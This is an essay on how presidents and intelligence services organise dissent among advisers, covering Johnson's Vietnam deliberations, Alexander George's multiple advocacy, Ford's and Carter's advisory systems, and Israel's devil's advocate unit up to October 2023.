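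Thomson argued that dissenters were domesticated without anyone having to plan it, because the doubters wanted to stay in the group and their colleagues wanted a clear conscience. Johnson reportedly greeted Moyers, another doubter, with an affectionate "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and Thomson's own superior called him his "favorite dove". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed the sense of acceptance.

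The government also used its doubters to defend the policy, because they were good at talking to critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working time on public relations about the war. Ball did similar work inside the government. In February 1965, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, sent Johnson a memorandum. Bundy (1965) reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that he had asked Ball to reply to Stevenson.

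The specialists who might have strengthened Ball's case were losing influence. Thomson observed that as an issue became more sensitive, senior generalists took it over and considered the papers too secret for the experts to review. Ball's one independent source was his own experience as a lawyer for French government agencies during France's war in Indochina. He told Johnson, in front of McNamara, that the French had made the same claims about enemy losses and new plans. This infuriated McNamara, but Ball had only his memory to set against the statistics from McNamara's department.

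Ball disagreed that his dissent was only a formality. He stayed because he was always included, and he believed that no other senior official would have urged restraint if he had left.

### What happened to Humphrey

Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's vice-president, had no such role to protect him. According to Washingtonian's *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (2014), he argued for getting out of Vietnam at his first meeting of the National Security Council and did not get another chance for a year. The vice-president is a member of the council by law, so Johnson moved discussion of the war to other meetings and did not invite him. Townsend Hoopes, a former Pentagon official whom George cites, wrote that Humphrey was excluded for "some months", until he decided to get back on the team.

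Humphrey also wrote to Johnson ten days after the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku in February 1965. The memorandum, which Lawrence reprints in *The Prisoner of Events in Vietnam*, is mainly about domestic politics. Humphrey argued that the public did not understand the war and that opposition would come from the Democrats' own supporters. He called 1965 "the year of minimum political risk" for cutting losses, after Johnson's landslide victory the previous November. Moyers said he gave Johnson the memorandum, but there is no definite evidence that Johnson read it.

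Johnson was still dismissive of Humphrey in December. When McGeorge Bundy suggested that Humphrey might ask the president of the Philippines for troops, Johnson answered that Humphrey should not "make any proposition to anybody about anything" (recording described in LBJ Tapes, *He's a Fool*).

Ball said that he would probably have resigned if Johnson had excluded him as he excluded Humphrey. The devil's advocate label may have helped Ball keep his place in the discussions, because it made his opposition a service to the president. Humphrey, by contrast, was telling Johnson, one of the most skilful politicians in the country, that he had misjudged the politics. Two men are too few to prove this, and Johnson may have had other reasons for distrusting Humphrey.

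### Why the two presidents chose differently

In *How Presidents Test Reality*, the political scientists Burke and Greenstein compare the decisions of 1954 and 1965 and conclude that both the advisory systems and the presidents' temperaments mattered. Eisenhower combined regular, well-prepared council meetings with informal advice, while Johnson relied more on small, loosely organised gatherings. On temperament, McGeorge Bundy told an interviewer for the LBJ Presidential Library (1969) that Johnson "both hates and craves good advice". The journalist Bob Schieffer, in *Advice and dissent*, called Burke and Greenstein's book an owner's manual for the National Security Council and drew a warning about secrecy from it.

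The conduct of the service chiefs also supports this explanation. In 1954 Radford and Ridgway disagreed openly, so Eisenhower heard a military case against a military proposal. By 1965, Thomson thought, McNamara's firm civilian control had led the services to replace their old rivalry with a united front, and Johnson heard no comparable dissent from a service chief.

But the two presidents were in different situations. Eisenhower had no troops fighting in Vietnam and had made no comparable promise to defend it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum of Meeting with the President* (1965) records that Johnson asked for Eisenhower's advice in February 1965, and that Eisenhower supported holding on, even if that eventually took several American divisions. As a former president, Eisenhower would not bear the consequences of his advice, but his answer suggests that his temperament alone would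 not have kept the United States out of the war in 1965.

Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts gave a different explanation in their 1979 book *The Irony of Vietnam: The System Worked*, on which Betts based his 1983 essay *Misadventure Revisited*. They argued that the system gave presidents real options and realistic warnings, and that presidents chose to do what was needed to avoid losing, knowing that it might not bring victory. McGeorge Bundy's memorandum of 7 February 1965 fits this well. In the excerpts that the historian KC Johnson gives to students in *History 3442*, Bundy recommends sustained bombing as worthwhile "even if it fails". Ball likewise remembered William Bundy giving one escalation a 10 or 15 per cent chance of success.

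The dispute in July was also partly about values. Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, which reproduces the Defense Department's internal history of the war, quotes McNamara's aide John McNaughton, who weighted American aims as 70 per cent avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent keeping territory from China, and 10 per cent giving the South Vietnamese a better life. Ball preferred a certain but limited humiliation now to the risk of a larger defeat later. Better facts might not have settled that disagreement. However, Gelb and Betts's account fits some advisers less well. According to Ball, McNamara thought the numbers proved that the war was winnable, and Rusk expected a lucky break like those he remembered from Korea.

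Other historians hold that Johnson had already decided. Berman argued in *Planning a Tragedy* that Johnson used the July debate to legitimise his choice. The talk of announcements and unanimity before Johnson entered the room supports this view, as does a cable of 17 July in which Cyrus Vance, McNamara's deputy, told McNamara that Johnson intended to approve the troop plan. Johnson may also have made his February decision before Humphrey warned him on the 17th. The day before, Bundy had written to Johnson, distinguishing how firm the president's decision to continue military action was from whether to declare it publicly.

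In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, Francis Bator, who served on Johnson's national security staff, argues that Johnson would have decided so early mainly because of his passion for his domestic programme. This resembles Roderick Kramer's political explanation of both Vietnam and the Bay of Pigs, and it makes Johnson look less like a captive of his advisers. McGeorge Bundy said in another interview for the LBJ Presidential Library (1969) that if Johnson had sided with Ball in 1965, the decision would have stuck. That is good evidence that Johnson was free to choose, but it does not establish that he was still undecided in July.

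If Burke and Greenstein are right, better advocacy might have helped, provided Johnson could tolerate it. Ball could have had a staff, and a general could have presented an independent estimate of what the war would require. If Gelb and Betts are right, another argument about the military odds would have added little, because Johnson already knew they were poor. An argument about the political cost of leaving might still have mattered, but Johnson had shut out Humphrey, who was making it.

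Better advocacy would be useless only if the president had already decided, and only while his mind stayed closed. A hearing held after he had decided might even strengthen the policy by making it look carefully considered. The evidence that Johnson had made up his mind is strong for July 1965 but weaker for autumn 1964. George mentions reports that Johnson had told his advisers more than once that he did not intend to lose South Vietnam. If he meant this absolutely, even an early case for withdrawal would have failed. But he had also asked for every option, and while his advisers prepared them, Ball's memorandum was with three colleagues who disagreed with it.

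## Alexander George's multiple advocacy and its trials under Ford and Carter

When Alexander George published his scheme in September 1972, quarrels among a president's officials had two familiar remedies. One was central control by a strong White House staff that analysed the options and kept the departments in line. Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were building such a system at the time. The other remedy was to leave the quarrels alone. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had argued that officials who pursue their own aims and adjust to one another's moves can often reach sensible policies without anyone directing them.

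George wanted presidents to use these quarrels, but he did not think the quarrels would regulate themselves. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, he cites the analyst Henry Rowen's observation that the officials with the most bargaining power do not necessarily have the best information. He proposed multiple advocacy as a middle course between control and free bargaining.

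### Three tasks and three conditions

Under the scheme, the president must ensure that every option worth considering has an advocate. The president must also give extra help to advocates who start with less, so that all have roughly comparable means of making their case, and ensure that someone spots and corrects faults in the process before they affect the choice.

George counted staff, information, access to the president, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and the ability to find allies in Congress or the press among an advocate's resources. An adviser's praise for a procedure is weak evidence that the procedure is fair, because it may favor that adviser. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, praised Truman for letting advisers argue in front of him as lawyers do in court. George pointed out that this orderly procedure worked to Acheson's advantage, because Truman relied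 on his knowledge of foreign affairs. Acheson disliked the looser discussions of ExComm in 1962, where he had less influence.

*A Study of Groupthink and Multiple Advocacy in Presidential Foreign Policy Fiascos* (Wilt, 2021) lists George's three conditions for multiple advocacy to work: resources must not be too unevenly distributed, the president must take part, and there must be time for argument and reply. George recognised that a crisis can remove the time for debate just when a president most needs to hear several sides.

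George had little experimental evidence to draw on. Joseph Bower had set up 58 mock budget committees of three Harvard business students each, giving members identical goals in some committees and different goals in others. George took the results to mean that conflict can help a group solve a problem but can also stop it from agreeing. Bower's committees decided by majority or unanimity. George suggested that a leader who decides alone after the debate might keep the benefit of conflict and avoid deadlock, but Bower had not tested that rule.

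### Nine malfunctions

George looked for faults in past American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation. He found nine, and kept the list in his 1980 book, *Presidential Decisionmaking in Foreign Policy*. Several of the decisions he studied show more than one fault.

1. The president and the advisers agree too quickly on what the problem is and how to respond. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman and his advisers immediately saw an act of aggression that the United States had to resist. The political scientists Richard Snyder and Glenn Paige noted that defining a situation in a certain way can exclude every course of action but one.
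2. The advisers disagree, but their disagreement does not cover all the serious options. George Kennan, the State Department's expert on the Soviet Union, hesitated in 1950 over sending ground troops to Korea. But he also wanted the United States to use whatever force it needed to expel the North Koreans, so his doubts were only about the means.
3. Nobody speaks for an unpopular option, such as giving up biological weapons before Nixon's formal reviews.
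4. The advisers settle their differences in private and bring the president a united recommendation, as Thomson thought Johnson's advisers had done over bombing North Vietnam.
5. The advisers agree among themselves that the president must face a difficult decision, but nobody tells him. In November 1950 Truman's advisers worried about General Douglas MacArthur's advance through North Korea without asking Truman to change his orders.
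6. The president depends on a single channel of information. In April 1965 Johnson sent troops to the Dominican Republic during a revolt, largely because the American embassy there warned of a communist takeover. He sent John Bartlow Martin, a former ambassador, to look for himself only once the intervention was under way.
7. Only a plan's supporters have tested its assumptions, as with the CIA's plan for the Bay of Pigs.
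8. An adviser gives the president a negative judgement, and the president does not ask a qualified group to examine it. When Kennedy was deciding in late 1961 to send more military advisers to South Vietnam, George Ball warned him, by Ball's account, that 300,000 Americans would be fighting there within five years. Kennedy dismissed the forecast. By the end of 1966 there were about 385,000.
9. The president is impressed by a consensus without finding out how firm it is, how the advisers reached it, or whether the facts justify it. Kennedy took the Joint Chiefs' apparent approval in April 1961 in this way.

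The case of November 1950 is more complicated than the list suggests. Chinese troops had entered the war, and MacArthur was still pushing north. According to the political scientist Richard Neustadt, Acheson and the military chiefs saw the danger, but none of them went to Truman. Late that month the Chinese attacked in force and drove the Americans back. Acheson and General Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff, later qualified Neustadt's version. At meetings on 21 November, Acheson had sounded fairly optimistic and had told his staff that MacArthur should have a chance to press his offensive before anyone changed his orders.

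George attributed the change of mood to events on the battlefield. The advisers' anxiety had peaked around 9 November, and then the Chinese broke contact and seemed to disappear. As quiet days passed, people in Washington began to hope that MacArthur might succeed. On 9 November it might have been enough for someone to tell Truman about the advisers' worries, but by 21 November they were less worried, and Truman needed someone to ask where the Chinese army had gone.

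In his later paper *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, George (1986) explains that a list of faults is useful in practice because whoever manages the process can often correct a malfunction without knowing whether it came from exhaustion, rivalry between departments or something else. If the president has only one source of information, for example, the manager can open a second without finding out why there was only one.

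The remedy has to suit the president, however. Adlai Stevenson noticed that Johnson was very uncomfortable if none of his advisers wholly approved of a decision he had just made. Other presidents worry so much about depending on their advisers that they do not get the full benefit of good advice. More argument might help these presidents, but it might drive one like Johnson back to a few loyal friends.

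### Why the custodian should have no other job

George wanted the president's national security adviser to be the custodian, who would balance the debate and could also open a new channel of information or have outsiders check a plan's assumptions. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* lists four jobs that the custodian should not do, because each would give the custodian a stake in the debate.

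A custodian who gives the president policy advice has a reason to favour one side when choosing speakers and summarising papers. A custodian who defends existing policy in public will find it awkward to invite people who think the policy is failing. If the custodian also guards the president's personal power, a wise but politically embarrassing option may never be discussed. A custodian who carries out decisions becomes responsible for their success, as the CIA's planners were in 1961, which makes it hard to judge reports that they are going wrong.

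The closest historical model was Robert Cutler, a Boston banker who ran Eisenhower's National Security Council. *The National Security Advisor and Staff* (Burke, 2024) describes how departments under Truman had increasingly sent their drafts straight to the council, where they clashed. Cutler set up a Planning Board of departmental representatives to work on papers before they reached the council. The board looked for agreement, but it also had to show the council where the departments remained divided. Any member could put a disagreement into a report in his own words, and Cutler could not soften it. At council meetings, Cutler kept the discussion on track and pointed out ambiguities but did not offer his own advice.

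Senator Henry Jackson's subcommittee later investigated this machinery, and critics complained that it was slow and produced lowest-common-denominator compromises. It also covered only the matters that Eisenhower put through it, so a custodian could not balance the debate on anything he kept out. Wilt relates that the council knew nothing about U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union until the Soviets shot down a plane in 1960, although Gordon Gray, then the national security adviser, did.

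McGeorge Bundy did the job very differently under Kennedy and Johnson. Kennedy abolished the Planning Board, and Bundy's staff began to write policy themselves. After the Bay of Pigs, the White House opened a Situation Room that received cables directly, so the president no longer depended on what the departments chose to forward. By George's standards this was an improvement. But Bundy's staff also began clearing the State Department's important outgoing cables, which drew them into daily operations. Bundy also took over the president's intelligence briefings. General Andrew Goodpaster, who had handled intelligence for Eisenhower, objected that no one man, however brilliant, could do the work of the agencies' analysts.

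Burke finds that Bundy mostly argues for his own views on the missile crisis tapes and does little to test the options or draw out neglected ones. In his memoranda to Johnson on Vietnam, Bundy often urged a deeper look at the choices, but the memoranda sometimes favoured the courses he preferred.

An episode from late 1964 shows how hard it is to tell a custodian from an advocate. State Department officials were pressing Johnson to support a NATO fleet that would carry nuclear missiles and have multinational crews. Bundy intervened, and Johnson declined to push the plan on the allies. The journalist Philip Geyelin presented Bundy as a neutral official protecting the president's freedom to choose. Two other writers George cites, Patrick Anderson and David Halberstam, thought Bundy had opposed the fleet all along and had waited for the right moment to act. Bundy's actions are consistent with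 both accounts, but the plan's supporters could hardly have trusted him to be neutral once they had heard the second.

Later presidents did not adopt George's restrictions. Burke includes personal advice and watching over the president's political interests among the modern national security adviser's responsibilities, and says the job may also include speaking in public and helping to carry out policy. George wanted to exclude all four roles. Burke still considers honest brokerage essential, and thinks involvement in operations is the riskiest of the added roles.

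### Destler's objections

I. M. Destler, then at the Brookings Institution, asked where the custodian's leverage would come from, which suggests why a pure custodian might not last. He had found the same gap in earlier plans to reorganise foreign policy. He thought even Cutler had much less influence than the custodian would need.

White House staff run no departments, so most of their power over other people comes from the president's confidence in them. Presidents tend to confide in people whose judgement they value, and then ask them for advice. If the custodian refuses to give it, the president may turn to somebody else, and cabinet secretaries will soon notice. Bundy was willing to give advice, but even he had trouble getting Kennedy's attention. In May 1961, a month after the Bay of Pigs, he had to ask for a regular time each day to discuss national security.

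Destler also thought George neglected what happens after a decision. He quoted Kissinger, who called it "nonsense" to suppose that officials consistently follow a presidential order and said he spent considerable time making sure they did. A department that loses the debate can still delay the policy or reinterpret it. If the custodian may not supervise how the policy is carried out, someone else with access to the president must, and that person becomes the custodian's rival.

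His third objection concerned the president's relations with his advisers. Theodore Sorensen had written that a president will be slow to overrule a cabinet officer who has staked his prestige on a position, and will listen more closely to the person who must carry out the decision than to a bystander. Equal staff and speaking time cannot remove that difference. To accept Ball's case in 1965, Johnson would have had to overrule Rusk and McNamara as well as change his policy.

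By 1986 George was putting less faith in formal structure. He wrote that repeated reorganisations had brought only marginal and uneven improvements, and that no single design would suit presidents as different as the freewheeling Franklin Roosevelt and the orderly Nixon. He put more weight on managing the process day by day and noticing malfunctions in time. This partly answers Destler's third objection, since a president who hates face-to-face conflict could read the arguments instead. It does not give the custodian leverage, which only the president can provide.

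Destler originally wanted to build the system around the secretary of state, whose senior officials could combine loyalty to the president with influence over daily operations. *In the Shadow of the Oval Office* (Daalder and Destler, 2009) accepts a mixed role for the national security adviser, who should advise the president while keeping a reputation as an honest broker and staying out of public view as far as possible. General Brent Scowcroft, who served under the first President Bush, is the usual example of an adviser who managed this. The mixed role avoids the problem of leverage, but it depends on the adviser's restraint, whereas George wanted a rule that would work with less restrained people.

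### Ford's Economic Policy Board

The best-documented early trial was in economic policy. Gerald Ford became president in August 1974, with inflation above 10 per cent and a recession under way. On 30 September he created the Economic Policy Board. Most of the cabinet belonged to the board, but an executive committee did its work. Treasury Secretary William Simon was chairman, and the other original members were the budget director, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, the head of the Council on International Economic Policy, and William Seidman, Ford's assistant for economic affairs. Ford later added more cabinet secretaries.

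Seidman, an accountant from Ford's home state of Michigan, ran the Board and came close to George's idea of a custodian. He had no department to defend and no strong economic doctrine. Roger Porter, a young political scientist, was the Board's executive secretary. He later wrote a book about it, comparing multiple advocacy with central control and with improvised arrangements.

The executive committee met almost every morning. Members knew the agenda in advance, and other departments sent representatives when a subject concerned them. The committee settled many questions itself. It took the larger ones to Ford, either in a memorandum listing the options and who supported each, or in a meeting where he could hear the argument. The frequent meetings made it difficult for a member to take a proposal to the president privately, because colleagues would hear about it the next morning and could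 ask to reply.

The first of three decisions that Porter examined closely was the economic programme Ford announced in January 1975. Three months earlier Ford had asked Congress for a tax increase to fight inflation, but as the recession deepened he proposed a $16 billion tax cut. Any president would find it difficult to admit so quickly that a policy no longer fits the facts, and a standing group that looked at new figures every day must have made it easier. But the Board already existed when Ford proposed the increase, so its routine had not prevented the original mistake.

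The second decision concerned the Soviet Union's large purchases of American grain in the summer of 1975. Farmers wanted to sell, dockworkers refused to load the ships because they feared higher food prices at home, and Kissinger, by then secretary of state, hoped to get Soviet oil in return. In October the two governments signed a five-year agreement that regulated the purchases. A foreign policy debate among diplomats and generals might easily have left out the farmers and dockworkers. The third decision, in April 1976, was whether to restrict shoe imports, which were hurting American manufacturers. Ford chose instead to help the affected firms and workers adjust.

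Porter did not claim that such a system guarantees wise decisions. In a passage quoted by Wilt, he wrote that a good process can show a president the benefits and drawbacks of competing aims but "cannot weigh those trade-offs for him". Porter had helped to run the organisation he was describing, which may have made his view of it more favourable.

The Board had advantages that a custodian in foreign policy would usually lack. Its members could all look at the same figures for prices and unemployment, while in 1961 and 1965 the people who ran the operations also supplied much of the evidence. Economic questions recur, so a member who lost one argument had a reason to keep to the rules for the next. Most members had their own staffs of economists. Ford was also comfortable with open disagreement, and no executive order could have guaranteed that.

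The Board also took a great deal of senior officials' time, and it did not control all economic policy, since energy had a separate council. Its members valued the process, but it depended on the president's support, and the Board ended with Ford's presidency. Jimmy Carter replaced it with a looser group in 1977.

### Carter, Brzezinski and the fall of the Shah

Carter took office determined that no adviser would dominate foreign policy as Kissinger had. He reduced the National Security Council's committees to two. A cabinet secretary usually chaired the committee that reviewed long-term policy, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, chaired the one that handled arms control, covert action and crises.

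Cyrus Vance, now secretary of state, complained in his memoirs that summaries of the committees' meetings went to Carter before the people who had attended could check them. Brzezinski's staff wrote the summaries, whereas under Cutler a department could have written its own paragraph. Vance sometimes found that the summaries did not match his memory of the discussion.

*Foreign Policy Under Carter* (Moens, 1990) tests the administration against George's model in four cases: the arms control proposals of early 1977, the war between Ethiopia and Somalia, the opening of full relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran. Moens concludes that Brzezinski changed from a broker into an advocate.

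In the autumn of 1978, strikes and huge demonstrations threatened the Shah, one of America's closest allies in the Middle East. Vance and his officials increasingly looked for a way to bring the moderate opposition into government. Brzezinski wanted the Shah to restore order first, with the army if necessary. On 3 November he telephoned the Shah himself to promise American support. He also followed events through Ardeshir Zahedi, the Iranian ambassador in Washington and a strong supporter of the Shah. On 9 November William Sullivan, the American ambassador in Tehran, cabled to suggest that Washington start to think about what it would do if the Shah fell.

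Carter did get an independent opinion in December, when the White House brought in George Ball, who had left government years before, to review the policy. Ball concluded that the Shah could no longer survive as an absolute ruler, and recommended that he hand power to a civilian government chosen with the help of a council of respected Iranians. He also objected to Brzezinski's private channel through Zahedi. Carter listened but would not tell another head of state to give up power.

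Brzezinski had agreed to Ball's appointment but came to regret it. In his memoirs he wrote that he had broken a basic rule of bureaucratic tactics, which is never to hire an impartial consultant on a subject one cares about without knowing beforehand what the consultant will say. That rule is sensible for an advocate, but it would defeat a custodian's purpose in hiring a consultant.

In January 1979 Carter sent General Robert Huyser to Tehran to help hold the Iranian army together. Huyser, who reported to the Pentagon, had more confidence in the army than Sullivan, who reported to the State Department. Vance supported a plan for an American envoy to meet Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, but Carter cancelled it. The Shah left Iran on 16 January. On 11 February the army declared itself neutral and the government he had left behind collapsed.

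Carter knew that his advisers disagreed, and he read Ball's report, so Brzezinski did not capture his judgement as the CIA's planners had captured Kennedy's on the Bay of Pigs landing. But Carter lacked a neutral official to make the two sides answer each other. Brzezinski would naturally have filled that role, but he was arguing one of the cases. Nobody required him to explain how the army would keep order if its conscripts refused to shoot, or Vance to explain why Khomeini would share power with moderates.

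A better custodian might not have saved American influence in Iran. Washington had few contacts with the religious opposition, and American officials did not know that the Shah had cancer. Carter's own habits mattered too. A critical article in Washington Monthly argued that he was by nature very reluctant to argue problems out with a circle of advisers and, as a former naval officer, preferred to hear the problem, weigh the alternatives and give an order. If so, George's condition that the president take part in the debate was only half met, whatever Brzezinski did.

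### Mixed results and divided advisers

Thirty years after the original article, George and the political scientist Eric Stern reviewed the evidence. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* finds that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped to improve decisions and uncover avoidable errors, but that administrations had applied them unevenly, which made the scheme difficult to evaluate. Such evidence is also hard to interpret because a president who sets up a balanced debate probably already wants to hear objections, and might have made better decisions than other presidents under any system.

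When multiple advocacy is practised unevenly, it is also easy to confuse with ordinary division. Carter's advisers in 1978 came closer to polythink, Mintz and Wayne's term for paralysing division, and were by no means a tight-knit group protecting its own agreement. Advisers hold different opinions and fight for them in both polythink and multiple advocacy, so the two can look alike from outside.

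One of their examples is the period before the attacks of 11 September 2001. People in the CIA knew that two members of al-Qaeda had entered the United States, and people in the FBI knew of strange activity at flight schools, but nobody connected the two. Each agency guarded its territory. George's second task, evening out the advocates' information, should have reduced this failure.

The 2012 debate over arming the rebels in Syria is harder to classify. Obama's political aides stressed the risks of getting involved, including that weapons would reach extremists. David Petraeus, the director of the CIA, warned that if the United States stayed out, extremists could spread from Syria into neighbouring countries and undo the gains of the Iraq War. Mintz and Wayne treat these competing frames as a symptom of polythink. But multiple advocacy is supposed to produce one-sided cases like these. They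 do damage when the president hears only one of them, or when nobody checks what each side leaves out.

Mintz and Wayne also suggest a way to measure division. An adviser's "decision matrix" consists of the options the adviser considers and the criteria for judging them. Someone who compares sanctions, negotiation and bombing on military, diplomatic and economic grounds has a matrix of nine cells. If the advisers' matrices are nearly identical, the group leans towards groupthink, and if they hardly overlap, it leans towards polythink. The measure doesn't capture disagreement between advisers who list the same options and criteria but rate the options very differently on each criterion. Mintz and Wayne partly address this by requiring other symptoms, such as leaks and open conflict, before they diagnose polythink.

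In *The Polythink Syndrome*, Mintz and Wayne apply their idea to decisions from before September 2001 to the 2014 campaign against Islamic State, and argue that leaders can use division productively. Replacing people sometimes helps. In Obama's second term, a reorganised team pursued negotiations with Iran, which the first-term team had been too divided to pursue. But Iran also had a new president, so the new team does not deserve all the credit.

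### Administrations since 2017

Donald Trump's first White House gave many people access to the president but little structure for using it. Pfiffner (2018), in *Organizing the Trump Presidency*, reports that up to ten staff members could walk into the Oval Office in the early days. Trump had written years before that too much structure stops a person from being imaginative. Ten people with access may offer more varied views than Johnson heard in 1965, but if they come in one at a time, none of them has to answer the others. Pfiffner argues that someone below the president has to manage the policy process and guard access.

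According to an opinion piece published by History News Network, Trump found the intelligence agencies' daily briefings long and boring and often skipped them. The piece is openly hostile to him, but the habit it describes would weaken any form of organised disagreement, because advisers who have seen the shared evidence can each choose which parts to mention to a president who has not.

In March 2025 senior officials in Trump's second administration debated air strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen in a group chat on the messaging service Signal. Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, had mistakenly added the editor of *The Atlantic* to the chat. In the messages that the magazine published, Vice President J. D. Vance called the strikes a mistake and saw a strong case for waiting a month, but he offered to support the team's consensus and keep his concerns to himself. Stephen Miller,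 a White House aide, then wrote that, as he had heard it, the president had given a green light, and the objections stopped.

Trump was not in the chat, though he may have heard the objection separately from the vice president. In the messages, advisers ended the argument by citing what they believed the president wanted, and no one proposed taking the disagreement back to him. That is close to the fourth malfunction on George's list, and a custodian's first duty would have been to report it.

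In May 2025 Trump removed Waltz and made Secretary of State Marco Rubio acting national security adviser as well. Kissinger had held both posts from 1973 to 1975. Combining them solves Destler's problem of leverage, because the person managing the debate also runs a department and has the president's confidence. But the custodian must then also advise on policy, defend it in public and carry it out.

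## Israel's devil's advocate unit, 1973 to 2023

After Egypt and Syria made a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a department to argue against its own assessments. The department is permanent, like the Catholic Church's promoter of the faith, so no leader has to decide in a crisis whether to appoint a critic. The department's formal Hebrew name means "control", in the sense of quality control, but Israelis often call it Ipcha Mistabra, a Talmudic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". In September 2023 its head argued that Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation, and Hamas attacked on 7 October.

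### The surprise of 1973

Israel had excellent information before the war of 1973. In November 1972 a source close to the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, reported that Sadat had decided to fight without waiting for new weapons. The same source later supplied the Egyptian war plan. But Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, and his chief analyst on Egypt believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could neutralise Israel's air force. In *How Israeli Intelligence Failures Led to a "Devil's Advocate" Role*, Kaplan (2017) described the military establishment as "captivated and captured" by this theory.

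Several of Zeira's own branch heads thought the signs pointed to war, Bar-Joseph (2025) writes in *Between Two Failures*, a Hebrew-language study of 1973 and 2023. One section chief tried for a week to raise the alarm in every meeting he could. Zeira told the cabinet that no war was in prospect and did not mention that some of his analysts disagreed. Bar-Joseph thinks that the ministers judged the danger better than Zeira did but that his certainty still led them to underestimate it.

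Prime Minister Golda Meir appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. Its two main reforms, according to Oren (2022) in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*, were to have the Foreign Ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, produce their own assessments, and to give the prime minister an intelligence adviser. The competing assessments did appear, but the adviser's post never became established. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, explains that the intelligence services threatened to isolate anyone who took the job, and that prime ministers did not want a go-between.

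Besides creating the devil's advocate department, military intelligence let any analyst circulate a "different opinion" memo. It did so in response to the case of Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the Southern Command whose superiors had disregarded his warnings before the 1973 war. The memo gives sincere dissenters a way to be heard, while the department is supposed to supply an opposing case even when all the analysts agree.

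### How the unit works

Until 2006, Kuperwasser ran military intelligence's research division, whose analysts the unit criticises. He describes the unit's staff as very experienced officers, known for unconventional thinking, whom the analysts respect. These officers regularly criticise the division's papers and write their own arguing against its conclusions. They also examine how the situation could suddenly become much worse, even when nobody in the defence establishment expects it to.

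The unit's memos go directly to the office of the head of military intelligence and to all major decision-makers. The head of research therefore cannot keep a disagreement from the cabinet, as Zeira did in 1973, or summarise the criticism of his division.

In practice, the unit's access to the evidence is more limited. Three Israeli specialists, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, published a history of the unit in 2023, which the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv reviewed in its *Intelligence Supervision* (2024). Their history describes a small department facing a huge organisation and falling further behind in its ability to go through the material and in its specialist and technical knowledge. Its staff sometimes do not know what others have already said or done. They can also find a paper hard to attack when the analysts have not stated their argument firmly or have mixed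 several together.

Criticism also strains the unit's relations with the analysts. The historians describe its purpose as "to shock, upset, shake, and destabilize" and acknowledge that people who do this may lose their place in the discussions where analysts form their assessments. They recommend combining confrontation with dialogue, so that analysts feel the critics are helping them. That should make analysts more willing to listen, but a critic who needs their goodwill also has a reason to soften the criticism.

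According to the history, the unit is most effective when the head of military intelligence trusts the person who runs it. Its standing has varied under successive intelligence chiefs. Tamir Hayman, who headed military intelligence from 2018 to 2021, decided to make the unit a civilian body, although press reports still describe the person who led it in 2023 as an officer.

In one chapter of *The Devil's Advocate* (Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, 2023), four men who had headed the unit or held senior posts there each discuss an episode from their own service: Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000, the cruise missile that Hezbollah unexpectedly turned out to have in 2006, the discovery of a Syrian nuclear reactor, and the Arab Spring. The book judges the unit by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, not by how often it is right. This standard is reasonable,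 since a unit that argues the opposite will be wrong whenever the analysts are right. But it makes failure hard to detect unless someone checks whether the analysts ever revise a paper because of the unit's objections. The introduction acknowledges that many people, including heads of research, doubt the unit's value.

### The "tenth man" rule

According to a popular story, Israel follows a "tenth man" rule. If nine advisers agree that a threat is not real, the tenth must assume they are wrong and investigate. The story became famous through the film *World War Z*, in which a Mossad agent uses the rule to explain why Israel was ready for a zombie plague. *The Devil's Advocate* pairs the film with a maxim from the American investor John Templeton, who said that people should follow the advice of ten engineers who agree on how to build a bridge, but should avoid a share that ten analysts all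 call cheap.

The real unit belongs to military intelligence, whereas the film's ten advisers belong to Israel's National Security Council, which the government created only in 1999. The unit has its own staff, who criticise papers routinely, whether or not everyone else agrees. Kuperwasser describes no tenth man rule. The unit can send its objections to the people in charge but cannot make them act, though the story makes dissent sound like a guarantee that Israel will prepare for an unlikely threat.

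### The warnings of September 2023

The most detailed account of the unit's warnings comes from a report by Israel's Channel 12 television, summarised in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Channel 12 quoted a letter of 3 December in which the unit's head, whom it did not name, listed four attempts to challenge the accepted view of Hamas.

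| Date in 2023 | What he did | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Wrote a note | Decision-makers in the army and the government |
| 26 September | Wrote a second note | The same |
| 26 September | Spoke at the annual strategic assessment session | Military intelligence |
| 27 September | Spoke at a weekly debate | The head of military intelligence |

The accepted view was that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. The officer argued that Hamas would soon launch a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

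The notes correctly warned of general danger, and the first came 16 days before the attack. But the passages that Channel 12 quoted do not give a date or mention fighters crossing the border to seize villages and army bases, so a minister who believed them might have prepared for rockets instead.

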